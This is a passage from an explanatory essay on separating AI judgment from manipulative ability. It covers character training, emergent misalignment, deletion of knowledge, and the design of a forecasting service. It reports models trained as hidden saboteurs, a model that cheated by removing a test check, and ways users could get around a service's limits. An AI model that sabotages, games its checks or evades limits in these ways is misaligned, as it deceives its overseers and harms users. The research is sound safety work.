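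Two other studies in the review are relevant to rationalization. Samway and colleagues tested more than 50 models on variations of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Reasoning written before the decision appealed more to duties, while explanations written afterwards appealed more to consequences. If the explanations reported the original reasons, they should have matched the earlier reasoning more closely. Nunes and colleagues compared the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgments of concrete cases. The values explained between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in the judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent in people.

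Reasoning can change what models decide. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it went from contributing almost every time to contributing a third of the time. In another study in the review, asking a model to consider what would have happened in other circumstances raised its accuracy on a moral test by 9 to 16 percent, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 4 percent. MINT Lab concludes that models have learned which conclusions sound defensible without the processes that lead people to them, which is too strong if it means that their reasoning has no influence on their decisions.

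Inconsistency makes an advisor unreliable, but it doesn't show that a model is bending its arguments toward a goal. The minister could test whether the system's explanations match its reasons by changing one fact at a time. If its stated reason for opposing the rumor is that civilians might panic, its opposition should weaken when she tells it that no civilian would hear the rumor.

### Training a character

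If moral skill doesn't settle how a system behaves, developers have to shape its behavior directly. AI companies do part of this through "character training", a stage of post-training that gives a model a consistent personality and apparent values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, summarize what the companies have published. Anthropic trains traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to guide its own training. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a document that lists the behavior it wants. Neither company has disclosed the full procedure, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version with three steps:

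1. The developers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, each describing a trait of the character.
2. A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers them without seeing it. Training then makes answers like the larger model's more likely and the model's own original answers less likely.
3. The model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and trains on those.

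Researchers trained each of three small models to adopt 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one, and a saboteur that hid malice in advice that looked helpful. To measure the effect, they told a model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without revealing which, then had another model guess the choice from its answers. After 25,000 such answers, they could rank about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after the models had learned the same character.

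The training had little or no effect on common benchmarks. The characters were also more stable under hostile prompting than those created by instructions or by adjusting a model's internal activity. The training comes close to separating disposition from ability, since it changed the models' behavior while leaving their knowledge intact. But the benchmarks didn't measure persuasion or scheming, and the same procedure produced the saboteur.

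### When one bad habit spreads

Character training relies on the ability of a few statements and examples to change many traits together. The same thing can happen by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, using 6,000 questions for each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models malicious, even though they received only a score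 and had no examples to copy.

The researchers then split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active. One feature stood out, and they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed malice in the models trained on bad advice.

A likely explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text people write. A malicious character would give harmful advice about cars, so training on such advice makes that character more likely in every conversation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing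 Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise traces the effect to a pattern of activity that exists in the model before the bad training starts.

Dispositions therefore seem to come in bundles that resemble characters in stories more than engineering categories. This is a problem for training an AI system to manipulate people so that it learns to detect manipulation. If the ministry trained its own advisor to write misleading offers, the advisor might start misleading the minister. Using a separate system would be safer.

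However, the traits in these bundles are only loosely linked. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training varied from question to question. They also tried different training schedules, but none taught the narrow task equally well while doing clearly less damage elsewhere. In the MACHIAVELLI games, agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying was often the milder option available.

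Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code by training it further on only about 200 harmless examples. This suggests that the insecure code had mainly changed which character the model adopted and had left most of its knowledge intact.

### Is a good model easier to turn bad?

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that good dispositions carry a risk. To avoid bad conduct, a model has to represent the difference between good and bad. The more precisely training isolates that difference, the easier it may be for someone to reverse it, making a scrupulous model unscrupulous while leaving everything else intact.

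The MACHIAVELLI experiments give this some support. Mujtaba and colleagues had built classifiers to recognize harm so that agents could avoid it. They then took agents that had trained with the artificial conscience and used the classifiers to favor bad conduct instead. Deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the levels of the agent that had trained only for points.

But if training models to be good made them easier to corrupt, models without that training should be harder to corrupt. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this. Examples of bad advice corrupted a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as much as they corrupted the ordinary version. Under reinforcement learning, o3-mini models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. Models may learn the distinction between good and bad characters from reading enough human writing, whether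 or not anyone trains them to be good.

Vetter and colleagues raised misalignment in a well-behaved model to as much as 62 percent by adjusting single features, and returned misaligned models almost to normal in the same way. The repair helps a developer who notices the problem, but it does not help the victims of someone who has a copy of the model and wants it corrupted. Blocking the relevant pattern might be more effective. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the misalignment did not return during a second pass through the training data after the researchers completely removed the pattern, whereas models in another study found ways around a milder penalty.

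These replies weaken the claim that making a model good makes it easier to turn bad, but they don't address the simpler worry that anyone who can foresee harm knows something about how to cause it.

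## Removing dangerous abilities during or after training

The most direct way to test whether two abilities can be separated in training is to remove one and see what happens to the other. The ministry's engineers could remove a system's skill at writing misleading offers, then check whether its forecasts stayed accurate and whether the skill returned after a little retraining.

Most removal experiments have dealt with knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Researchers have tried keeping it out of the training data, suppressing it in a finished model, and confining it during training to parts of the model that they can delete.

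### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. A language model picked out key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched the training data for them. For the main stage of training, the researchers removed every document that contained enough of these terms to raise suspicion, 8.4 percent of the total. For the final stage, they ran the flagged documents through a small classifier for some models and removed only those it classified as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

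The result was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard four-choice test of hazardous biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess. In a second version of the test, they hid the list of choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading.

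The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on hazardous biology, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Each retraining run took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data would be a bigger obstacle, since the dataset they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

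But filtering removed facts and left the ability to reason with them. When the researchers put a scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Similarly, a system that had never read about the rival's army could still use the army's weaknesses in a deception if the minister described them.

### Suppressing knowledge in a finished model

Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model. In a method called circuit breaking, developers collect some texts on the subject they want to remove and some on other subjects. They then train the model so that its internal activity stays the same on the ordinary texts but becomes unrelated to the original on the hazardous ones. If the original activity is a list of numbers h₀ and the new activity is h, training pushes their cosine similarity toward zero:

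cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (|h| |h₀|)

For example, if h₀ is (3, 4) and h becomes (4, −3), the top of the fraction is 4 × 3 + (−3) × 4 = 0. The activity is as strong as before but points in an unrelated direction, so the model's later layers can no longer use it in the usual way.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking initially hid hazardous biology about as well as filtering the training data did. It also kept models from using hazardous facts in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models learned no hazardous biology from the same articles. The knowledge had apparently survived circuit breaking, so a customer who adapted such a model for a harmless purpose might restore that knowledge by accident. Combining the two methods gave better protection,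 but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put hazardous facts in the prompt.

Unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the abilities can be separated. If the engineers suppressed deception this way and the forecasts stayed accurate, the system might have stopped deceiving while still being able to.

### Confining knowledge to deletable parts

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia in such a way that they could later delete its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Training followed these steps:

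1. When an article has a biology label, the whole model reads it, but training adjusts only the reserved parts.
2. For a sample of articles on other subjects, training switches the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. For all remaining articles, training adjusts the whole model as usual.
4. After training, the developers set the reserved parts to zero.

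On subjects unrelated to biology, the resulting model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less computing power. The researchers then retrained it on biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had never lost the subject. They did the same for models from which they had removed biology in other ways:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology text needed (tokens) |
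|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parts | 350 | 92 million |

This method also works better than filtering when some labels are missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to delete the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changes those parts, as labeled text does. This could matter a great deal for removing the ability to manipulate people, since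 nobody could label every manipulative passage in a large body of human writing.

The original method, described in *Gradient Routing* (2024), needed labels for only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA". Researchers directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from these tokens into certain neurons, then deleted those neurons. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its prediction error was up by 0.182 on hazardous biology and only 0.032 on general web text.

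Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting any of them left general performance close to that of an ordinary model. When half the labels were missing, the model still predicted text on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Much of predicting a virology paper depends on knowing English and how scientists write, so even the 60 percent figure does not necessarily mean that deletion failed.

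Roland and colleagues also compared models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, they fell further behind on the deleted subjects but not on the others. Factual knowledge seems to get easier to separate as models grow, though nobody has confirmed this in the largest models. The researchers warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

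### Why skills may be harder to remove than facts

These experiments removed knowledge of subjects such as virology and nuclear physics, and in one case of a language, but none removed persuasion, deception or strategic planning.

The details of how to make a virus more infectious appear in a small number of specialist documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily work out the details. Persuasion appears in many kinds of writing, including novels, advertisements, sermons and family arguments. A keyword filter that caught it would have to include phrases as common as "please" and "trust me", so it would remove from the training data most of what people have written to each other.

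Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a system can rebuild these skills from general reasoning. To invent a lie, it only needs to work out what someone believes now and what they would do if they believed something else. A good forecaster of human behavior can already do both. The minister's search loop chose the false rumor even though nobody had trained the predictor to deceive. The chatbots in the political experiments persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts quickly. Removing these sources of persuasive power would also remove much of what makes the system a good advisor.

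Attempts to filter out bad behavior support this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from their training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge from a few documents but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular knowledge. A model may even need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. Persuasion and planning are skills rather than tendencies, but they don't depend on a few documents either.

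Part of a model's persuasive skill may still be removable. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor on a distinct dataset of 56,283 conversations, which a developer could leave out or confine to a module. Doing so would remove the advantage of targeted training, but not the persuasiveness that comes with general knowledge.

The closest experiment is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model also returned the program that tested its answer, so it could cheat by returning a fake test that always passed or by removing the check that it had used each number only once. The researchers' monitor detected only the fake tests. When they penalized the cheating it detected, the model stopped faking tests but removed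 the check in about 26 percent of its attempts.

The researchers then left the rewards unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which parts of the model would learn from each attempt. Flagged attempts updated only a set of extra neurons that could be deleted later. With these neurons in place, the model faked tests in up to 38 percent of attempts. After the researchers deleted them, the model almost never cheated in either way, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

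This shows that developers can delete a model's behavior, as well as its knowledge, without catching every example. But faking a test takes little skill, and the model had already cheated in 4.7 percent of attempts before this training. Deleting the neurons removed a newly learned habit but may have left the ability to cheat intact, so the result is better evidence about changing dispositions than about removing skills.

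### Where social reasoning sits

A skill should be easier to delete if it occupies a separate part of the model. Reasoning about other minds is an important case, because manipulation and good advice both depend on it.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such places in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks, each with pairs of nearly identical questions that have different answers, such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. They counted a neuron as important if its activity differed between the two questions and that difference affected the answer. They disabled the most important 0.1 percent of neurons for each task by replacing their activity on one question with their activity on the other, then tested the model on all the other tasks.

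| Disabled neurons | Loss of accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Social reasoning seems to have some neurons of its own, but disabling them left most of the ability intact and did much less damage than disabling the neurons for formal reasoning. The social tasks included moral judgments as well as questions about beliefs, goals and emotions. Since tasks of the same kind tended to share neurons, disabling these neurons to prevent manipulation would probably damage an advisor's moral judgment too. None of the tasks measured persuasion or deception.

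Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found much less separation. They looked for the parameters that most affected a model's understanding of false beliefs. In one example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. Changing about 0.001 percent of the parameters impaired this understanding. In Llama 3 8B, the average score on these tasks fell from 62 to 49 percent. But the same changes made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most also did worse on a broad exam, with some of the largest losses in subjects such as business ethics.

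The parameters affect how the models keep track of word order, so Wu and colleagues had damaged something that social reasoning depends on, not a separate faculty for it. They found no such parameters in the one model that tracks word order differently. For each model, they reported the setting that hurt social reasoning most, which probably exaggerates the effect.

Some components support almost everything a model does. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), deleting a single attention head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average score on 13 tests from 70.3 to 29.1. The model's scores on two programming tests fell to zero, but it could still rhyme.

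Developers can also try to build these divisions into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into four "experts", for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples with each sentence labeled for one expert, then trained a router to choose between experts, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples. The experts remained largely specialized. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores in mathematics, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. But removing the language expert damaged performance on everything, and some groups of reasoning tasks relied on several experts at once. The tests didn't cover persuasion, so they don't show whether a model without its social expert would be worse at manipulating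 people.

Many large models already divide their layers into experts, but these aren't designed to handle separate subjects. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. For each of three languages and three other areas, including mathematics and code, the researchers chose the 16 experts most associated with that area. They set a strict standard before disabling any of them. Disabling a group had to do more damage than disabling 16 random experts, and at least three times as much damage to the group's own area as to any comparable one.

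Only the Arabic group passed reliably. Spanish passed clearly on one collection of texts and only just on another. Disabling the mathematics group lowered the score on a mathematics test by 16 points, but also lowered the score on a general reasoning test by 11. The tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively, so the figures are rough. Salomone and colleagues suggest that a distinctive script and vocabulary are easier to separate than kinds of reasoning, which rely on the same parts of the model. If so, manipulation is likely to be harder to separate than Arabic, as mathematics was.

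### Limiting generality

If developers can't remove dangerous skills from a general system, they could build less general systems instead, an option the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Gaining power in the real world takes many abilities at once, so a system that excels at a narrow range of tasks is less likely to do it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, plans very well at Go but can't persuade people.

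Limiting a system's generality makes it less useful. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build general systems, partly because some valuable tasks require many different abilities. Answering the minister's question is one such task, because forecasting how the rival will respond to an offer requires understanding the rival's politics, army, economy and leaders. A forecaster narrow enough to be harmless might know too little to warn her about the second offer. Limiting generality is more promising where good judgment needs only a small body of knowledge, as with forecasts of crop yields or hospital admissions.

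### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would remove the ability to manipulate people from a model that is good at both manipulation and judgment, then measure everything that changed. The model would have to be fairly capable, because removing an ability it barely has would reveal little. Han and colleagues found no separation between different kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, a much weaker model.

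Researchers could train four versions of the model on the same text:

- an ordinary version, for comparison;
- a version with a deletable module for manipulation, which learns from examples such as scams, propaganda and deceptive negotiations;
- a version with a module of the same size for Lisp, to show how much damage deletion does by itself;
- a version with a module for predicting how people will react, to find out whether manipulation depends on it.

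If planning depends on prediction more than the reverse, the same may be true of manipulation. Deleting the manipulation module might then leave predictions mostly intact, although manipulation should be badly damaged if the prediction module is deleted.

The researchers would test every version before deletion, after deletion and after retraining:

| Measurement | Method |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | How far people come to believe a harmless falsehood after talking to the model |
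| Honest persuasion | The same, with true claims |
| Strategic planning | Success in long negotiations where the model must hide its goal |
| Forecasting | Squared error on later events, including people's reactions |
| Moral judgment | Dilemmas, and plans that hide an ethical problem among irrelevant details |
| Detecting deception | Share of lies and of honest statements that the model classifies correctly |
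| General ability | Exams and programming tasks |
| Recovery | Amount of retraining needed before manipulation returns |

Before testing manipulation, researchers would have to train away any reluctance to manipulate, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the model had refused. They would also need many participants, and would tell them the truth afterwards. If people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably distinguishing a 9-point effect on belief from a 6-point one takes about 1,100 people per version.

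Researchers should decide in advance what counts as success, as Salomone and colleagues did. For example, the percentage drop in manipulation might have to be at least three times the drop in any measure of judgment, and clearly larger than the drop in manipulation when they delete the Lisp module. If manipulation fell by 60 percent and forecasting by 5 percent, that would be strong evidence that developers can separate the two abilities. If forecasting fell by 40 percent instead, it would suggest that both depend on many of the same parts of the model.

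The researchers should also try to restore the model's ability to manipulate without retraining it. They could let the model write twelve replies at each turn and have a separate predictor choose the most persuasive, as in the political experiments. If the model then manipulated people as well as it did before, removing the ability would offer little protection against a user who could write a short program to do the same.

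If manipulation hardly fell, the likely explanations would be that the labels missed too many examples, so the rest of the model learned the skill anyway, or that the model was rebuilding the skill from general reasoning. To distinguish these, the researchers could compare replies the model writes immediately with replies it writes after reasoning at length. A model that has to work out each deception from scratch should be much worse at manipulating people when it replies without reasoning first.

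## Separating uses instead of abilities

Even if developers can't remove a capable model's ability to manipulate people, people still decide what to build on it. A ministry could license a general language model and turn it into a forecasting service, or into a program that tests propaganda on simulated voters. Both could run on the same model, but each would need its own software, data and staff, so the ministry could pay for one without the other. On this view, the abilities the tools share matter less than which tools people build, who gets them and when.

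The current supply of tools gives this view some support. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the main obstacle to AI tools for finding the truth in 2024 was the quality of the models. By 2026, many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the bigger obstacle was that few people had seriously worked on building them. Better models therefore don't automatically bring better judgment, and people who care about it can change how soon it comes.

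### Leong's wisdom explosion

An "intelligence explosion" would occur if AI systems designed more capable successors, which then did the same even faster. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong argues that leading AI companies are aiming for one and that it would most likely end in catastrophe, because the technology spreads, attackers have to succeed only once, and rivals race to stay ahead. He would aim instead for a wisdom explosion, in which each gain in wisdom should make the next one easier, because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. He would prefer this to happen in a cluster of cooperating organizations, whose staff and AI systems make one another wiser, rather than inside a single AI system.

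Leong deliberately leaves wisdom loosely defined. His example is a coalition of AI safety groups that could strategize and coordinate wisely, and persuade people without manipulating them, which would make him feel much better about humanity's chances. Those abilities would also make the coalition more powerful. His argument can allow for that, as long as careful people gain more from wisdom than reckless ones do.

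He thinks relatively weak models may be enough, since the wisest people don't all have exceptional intellects. If so, developers could pursue wisdom without building the stronger models that advance everything else, and perhaps before an intelligence explosion begins. Zhu and Lazar's results only partly support this, since their small models seemed to have nearly as much moral knowledge as leading ones but used it less.

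In a footnote, Leong concedes that OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, makes a wisdom explosion at a low level of capability less likely. The model was a sign that computing power used while answering would matter more in future. This could weaken his case in two ways. Wisdom may need a lot of that computing power, so even a weak model would need a lot of it to be wise. Or longer reasoning may make weak models smarter in general, so an intelligence explosion could start from weak models too. Leading models now routinely reason at length. Claude Fable 5 judged research proposals better when it reasoned for longer, which is weak evidence that more computation improves judgment.

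In later forum comments, Leong expressed stronger doubts, worrying that "most wisdom capabilities might be acceleratory", meaning they would speed up AI development, and that wisdom might be a key bottleneck for capabilities. Good research judgment, for example, would improve both wisdom and capabilities. A commenter on Ben Goldhaber's *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* raised a related problem of timing. If good reasoning in fields with little data requires a large increase in general ability, people working on it might succeed before anyone is ready for the other consequences of that increase.

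Leong also expects reckless and malicious people to want wisdom less, especially when they could pursue flashier capabilities. Human forecasting is a partial test of this premise, and so far it fits. In the Forethought essay, Finnveden observes that good forecasting practices are useful but haven't spread widely. He guesses that this is because professions change slowly and the practices don't help enough for an outsider to beat an experienced professional who ignores them. But he expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because it will eventually have large advantages over human experts. A general planning an invasion would then want it as much as a peace negotiator would.

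The premise is more plausible for wisdom that includes concern for others. A minister who wants to seize a border district would get little help from an advisor that asks whether she should seize it, but a lot from one that notices gaps in her intelligence reports.

Reckless people might also be unable to start a wisdom explosion. Leong thinks operators need a minimum of wisdom because they are part of the system, and that foolish ones would take longer or need more capable models. Forethought suggests in a 2026 analysis that this disadvantage will shrink. Building a tool to track misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of. As AI systems take over the development work, the main requirement becomes computing power, which is "more symmetrically available". Foolish operators may stay at a disadvantage longest in fields like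 philosophy, where developers still depend on human judgment to recognize a good answer.

If reckless people do get wisdom tools, Leong expects them to use the tools badly, because they won't know what to ask. He grants that a more capable system could suggest better questions, though its users might ignore them. But the minister who wants the border district knows what to ask, because her question is the same one an honest minister would ask.

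Leong hopes that a wise system might make reckless people realize their foolishness and then delete the system, hand it to someone more responsible, or start to reform. That could work on a minister who hadn't realized that seizing the district would start a war she would lose, but not on one who expected to win and didn't mind the deaths. Good advice restrains people whose plans rest on mistakes, but it also helps people with bad aims carry out sound plans.

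He also proposes that responsible groups use wisdom tools to persuade irresponsible ones without manipulating them. The conspiracy experiments suggest this is feasible, since GPT-4o still argued effectively against conspiracy theories when researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. But this safeguard works only if users choose to give that instruction.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber proposes giving good advisors to everyone instead of relying on careful people to gain more. He imagines every government consulting AI advisors whose reasoning other governments can trust, so that they all see the same dangers and know that the others do too. In the border dispute, the rival's advisor would warn the rival that the fourth offer might be a trick to empty its barracks, so the trick would probably fail.

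This protects the rival only if its advisor is about as good as the minister's and its leaders listen to it. Goldhaber lists other reasons for doubt. Advisors might flatter their users, developers might build in bias, and many groups will claim to offer truthful AI whether or not they do. Building trustworthy advisors may also take much longer than building smarter ones.

### Which advantages would last?

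If timing matters, people who want better judgment should work on things that would otherwise come late. Finnveden gives two conditions for a project to have a lasting effect. It should not solve a problem that more computing power will solve anyway, and it should not duplicate work that industry already has strong reasons to do.

The first condition comes from the "bitter lesson" of AI research, the observation that methods using growing computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Suppose a programmer at the ministry spends a year writing a fixed procedure for diplomatic forecasts, which looks up how often similar talks succeeded and then adjusts for the current leaders. Next year's model may do all this without the procedure. Finnveden expects future forecasters to look up such rates when they help, but not to follow hard-coded steps.

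The second condition rules out making AI systems better at long tasks or at using software designed for people. Both would help a forecaster, but companies already have huge incentives to work on them. Finnveden still sees some value in improvements that don't last, since the people who make them learn skills they can apply to later models.

He thought in 2024 that automatically generating and grading forecasting questions met both conditions. It clearly meets the first, because more computing power produces more questions, but it may no longer meet the second. Forethought's 2026 analysis concludes that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting, and that developers can improve forecasting tools without serious trouble judging their quality.

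Training models on text in chronological order looks more durable. It would let researchers stop training at any date in the text and test how well the model forecasts what came next. Companies can't add this to a finished model, and they are unlikely to risk it in an expensive training run until smaller trials show that it does no harm. The lack of reliable dates already limits research. Finnveden describes a forecasting system by Halawi and colleagues that could read only a few websites whose articles were easy to date.

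Experiments that test which arguments lead people to the truth and which mislead them probably meet both conditions best. They need human participants, so faster AI researchers can't speed them up much. Past events are also harder to use in them, because researchers can train a model without last year's news but can't make a person forget it. Finnveden suspects that the results will differ between technical questions, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw, and political ones, such as what would follow from a deal with China. Companies have less reason to study the political questions carefully.

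However, neither condition requires a project to improve judgment more than it amplifies power. A study that identifies the arguments most likely to mislead people would help a propagandist as much as a teacher, and might help both for equally long.

Forethought expects trust to become one of the scarce resources once AI systems can do most of the development work. People adopt tools they trust, and widely used tools gain more trust. An early tool that doesn't deserve that trust may keep its position by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could exploit this by building a tool that appears neutral. Forethought therefore favors getting good tools into use early, even before they work very well, and keeping records that outsiders can inspect when they dispute which tools deserve trust. Groups with good incentives but little money could test tools built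 by richer organizations, which may cost less than building their own.

### A forecasting service in detail

Suppose the ministry builds a forecasting service on a general model and opens it to officials, journalists and opposition parties. Its designers want it to help people judge policies without helping them manipulate anyone. They could make these choices:

| Part | Design choice | How a user could get around it |
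|---|---|---|
| Data | Train on public events with known outcomes, and leave out records of how individuals responded to persuasion | News reports also show how the public reacted to speeches and scandals |
| Scaffold | Give a probability, reasons and similar past cases, but never draft a message | The user writes the messages and asks for a forecast about each |
| Scaffold | Refuse to compare messages | The user asks about the events the messages would cause |
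| Scaffold | Round every forecast to the nearest 10 points | The user asks many slightly different questions |
| Access | Allow each user 50 questions a day | The user opens more accounts, or needs only a few answers |
| Access | Publish every question after a month | The user acts within the month |

Rounding makes forecasts only slightly less accurate for honest users. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Rounding moves an accurate forecast by at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.0025 to the error, and about 0.0008 on average if forecasts are evenly spread. By comparison, the good treaty forecaster in the earlier example had an error of 0.09. But someone choosing between messages often needs to see small differences. If one message gives a voter a 52 percent chance of supporting the treaty and another gives 54 percent,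 the service would return 50 percent for both.

A user could recover the lost detail by asking whether support will exceed 40 percent, then 41 percent, and so on, which is one reason to limit the number of questions. The limit also prevents the kind of message selection that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. With at least twelve possible replies per turn, a ten-turn conversation takes at least 120 forecasts per voter, or 1.2 million for 10,000 voters. At 50 questions a day, one account would need more than 65 years.

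The minister needs only four forecasts to compare her four offers. Limits on access therefore do much more to stop mass persuasion than to stop one well-planned deception.

She could also get around the ban on comparing messages by asking how likely a treaty is if newspapers report that the rival's ally is about to desert it, and how likely it is if they don't. Using the figures from the earlier table, with candor as the alternative, the chances are 80 and 55 percent, so even the rounded answers would differ by at least 20 points. She would learn that the rumor works without mentioning her plan to start it. An honest official might ask the same two questions to decide whether to deny a rumor that was already circulating.

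In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that filters outside a model cannot fully replace judgment inside it. They also apply this limit to using the Scientist AI as a guardrail.

Publishing the questions would also help by letting others respond. If an opposition party saw that the minister had asked which offer would send the rival's reserves home, it could demand an explanation. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. But openness could also weaken an honest minister's negotiating position. If the rival read that she expected it to accept the third offer after some haggling, it could haggle for longer. The month's delay in publishing prevents this,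 but it would hide plans for a surprise attack just as well.

Whoever runs the service could also use it to manipulate its users. Suppose the ministry publishes 499 honest forecasts and then one lie, about a war it wants. Its reputation for accuracy would make the lie more convincing, and its track record would still look excellent afterward, because the lie can raise the average squared error over all 500 forecasts by at most 1/500.

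Finnveden suggests tests that could catch some of this. Evaluators could ask pairs of questions that are alike except for whose interests the answers affect, and check whether the system becomes more evasive or relies on different sources. They could also test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with the system. He thinks laws might help, such as one forbidding an AI system from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. He is warier of laws against blatant falsehoods by AI, because politicians could use them to push their own agendas.

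Goldhaber would give advisors a duty like that of a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient wants something else, and who also has obligations to the public. An advisor with such a duty might refuse to help the minister plan an invasion. He warns that companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development. A ministry would have the same incentive to train away concerns about its foreign policy.

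### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they watch for and the protections they plan to add when a model acquires those abilities. The companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list.

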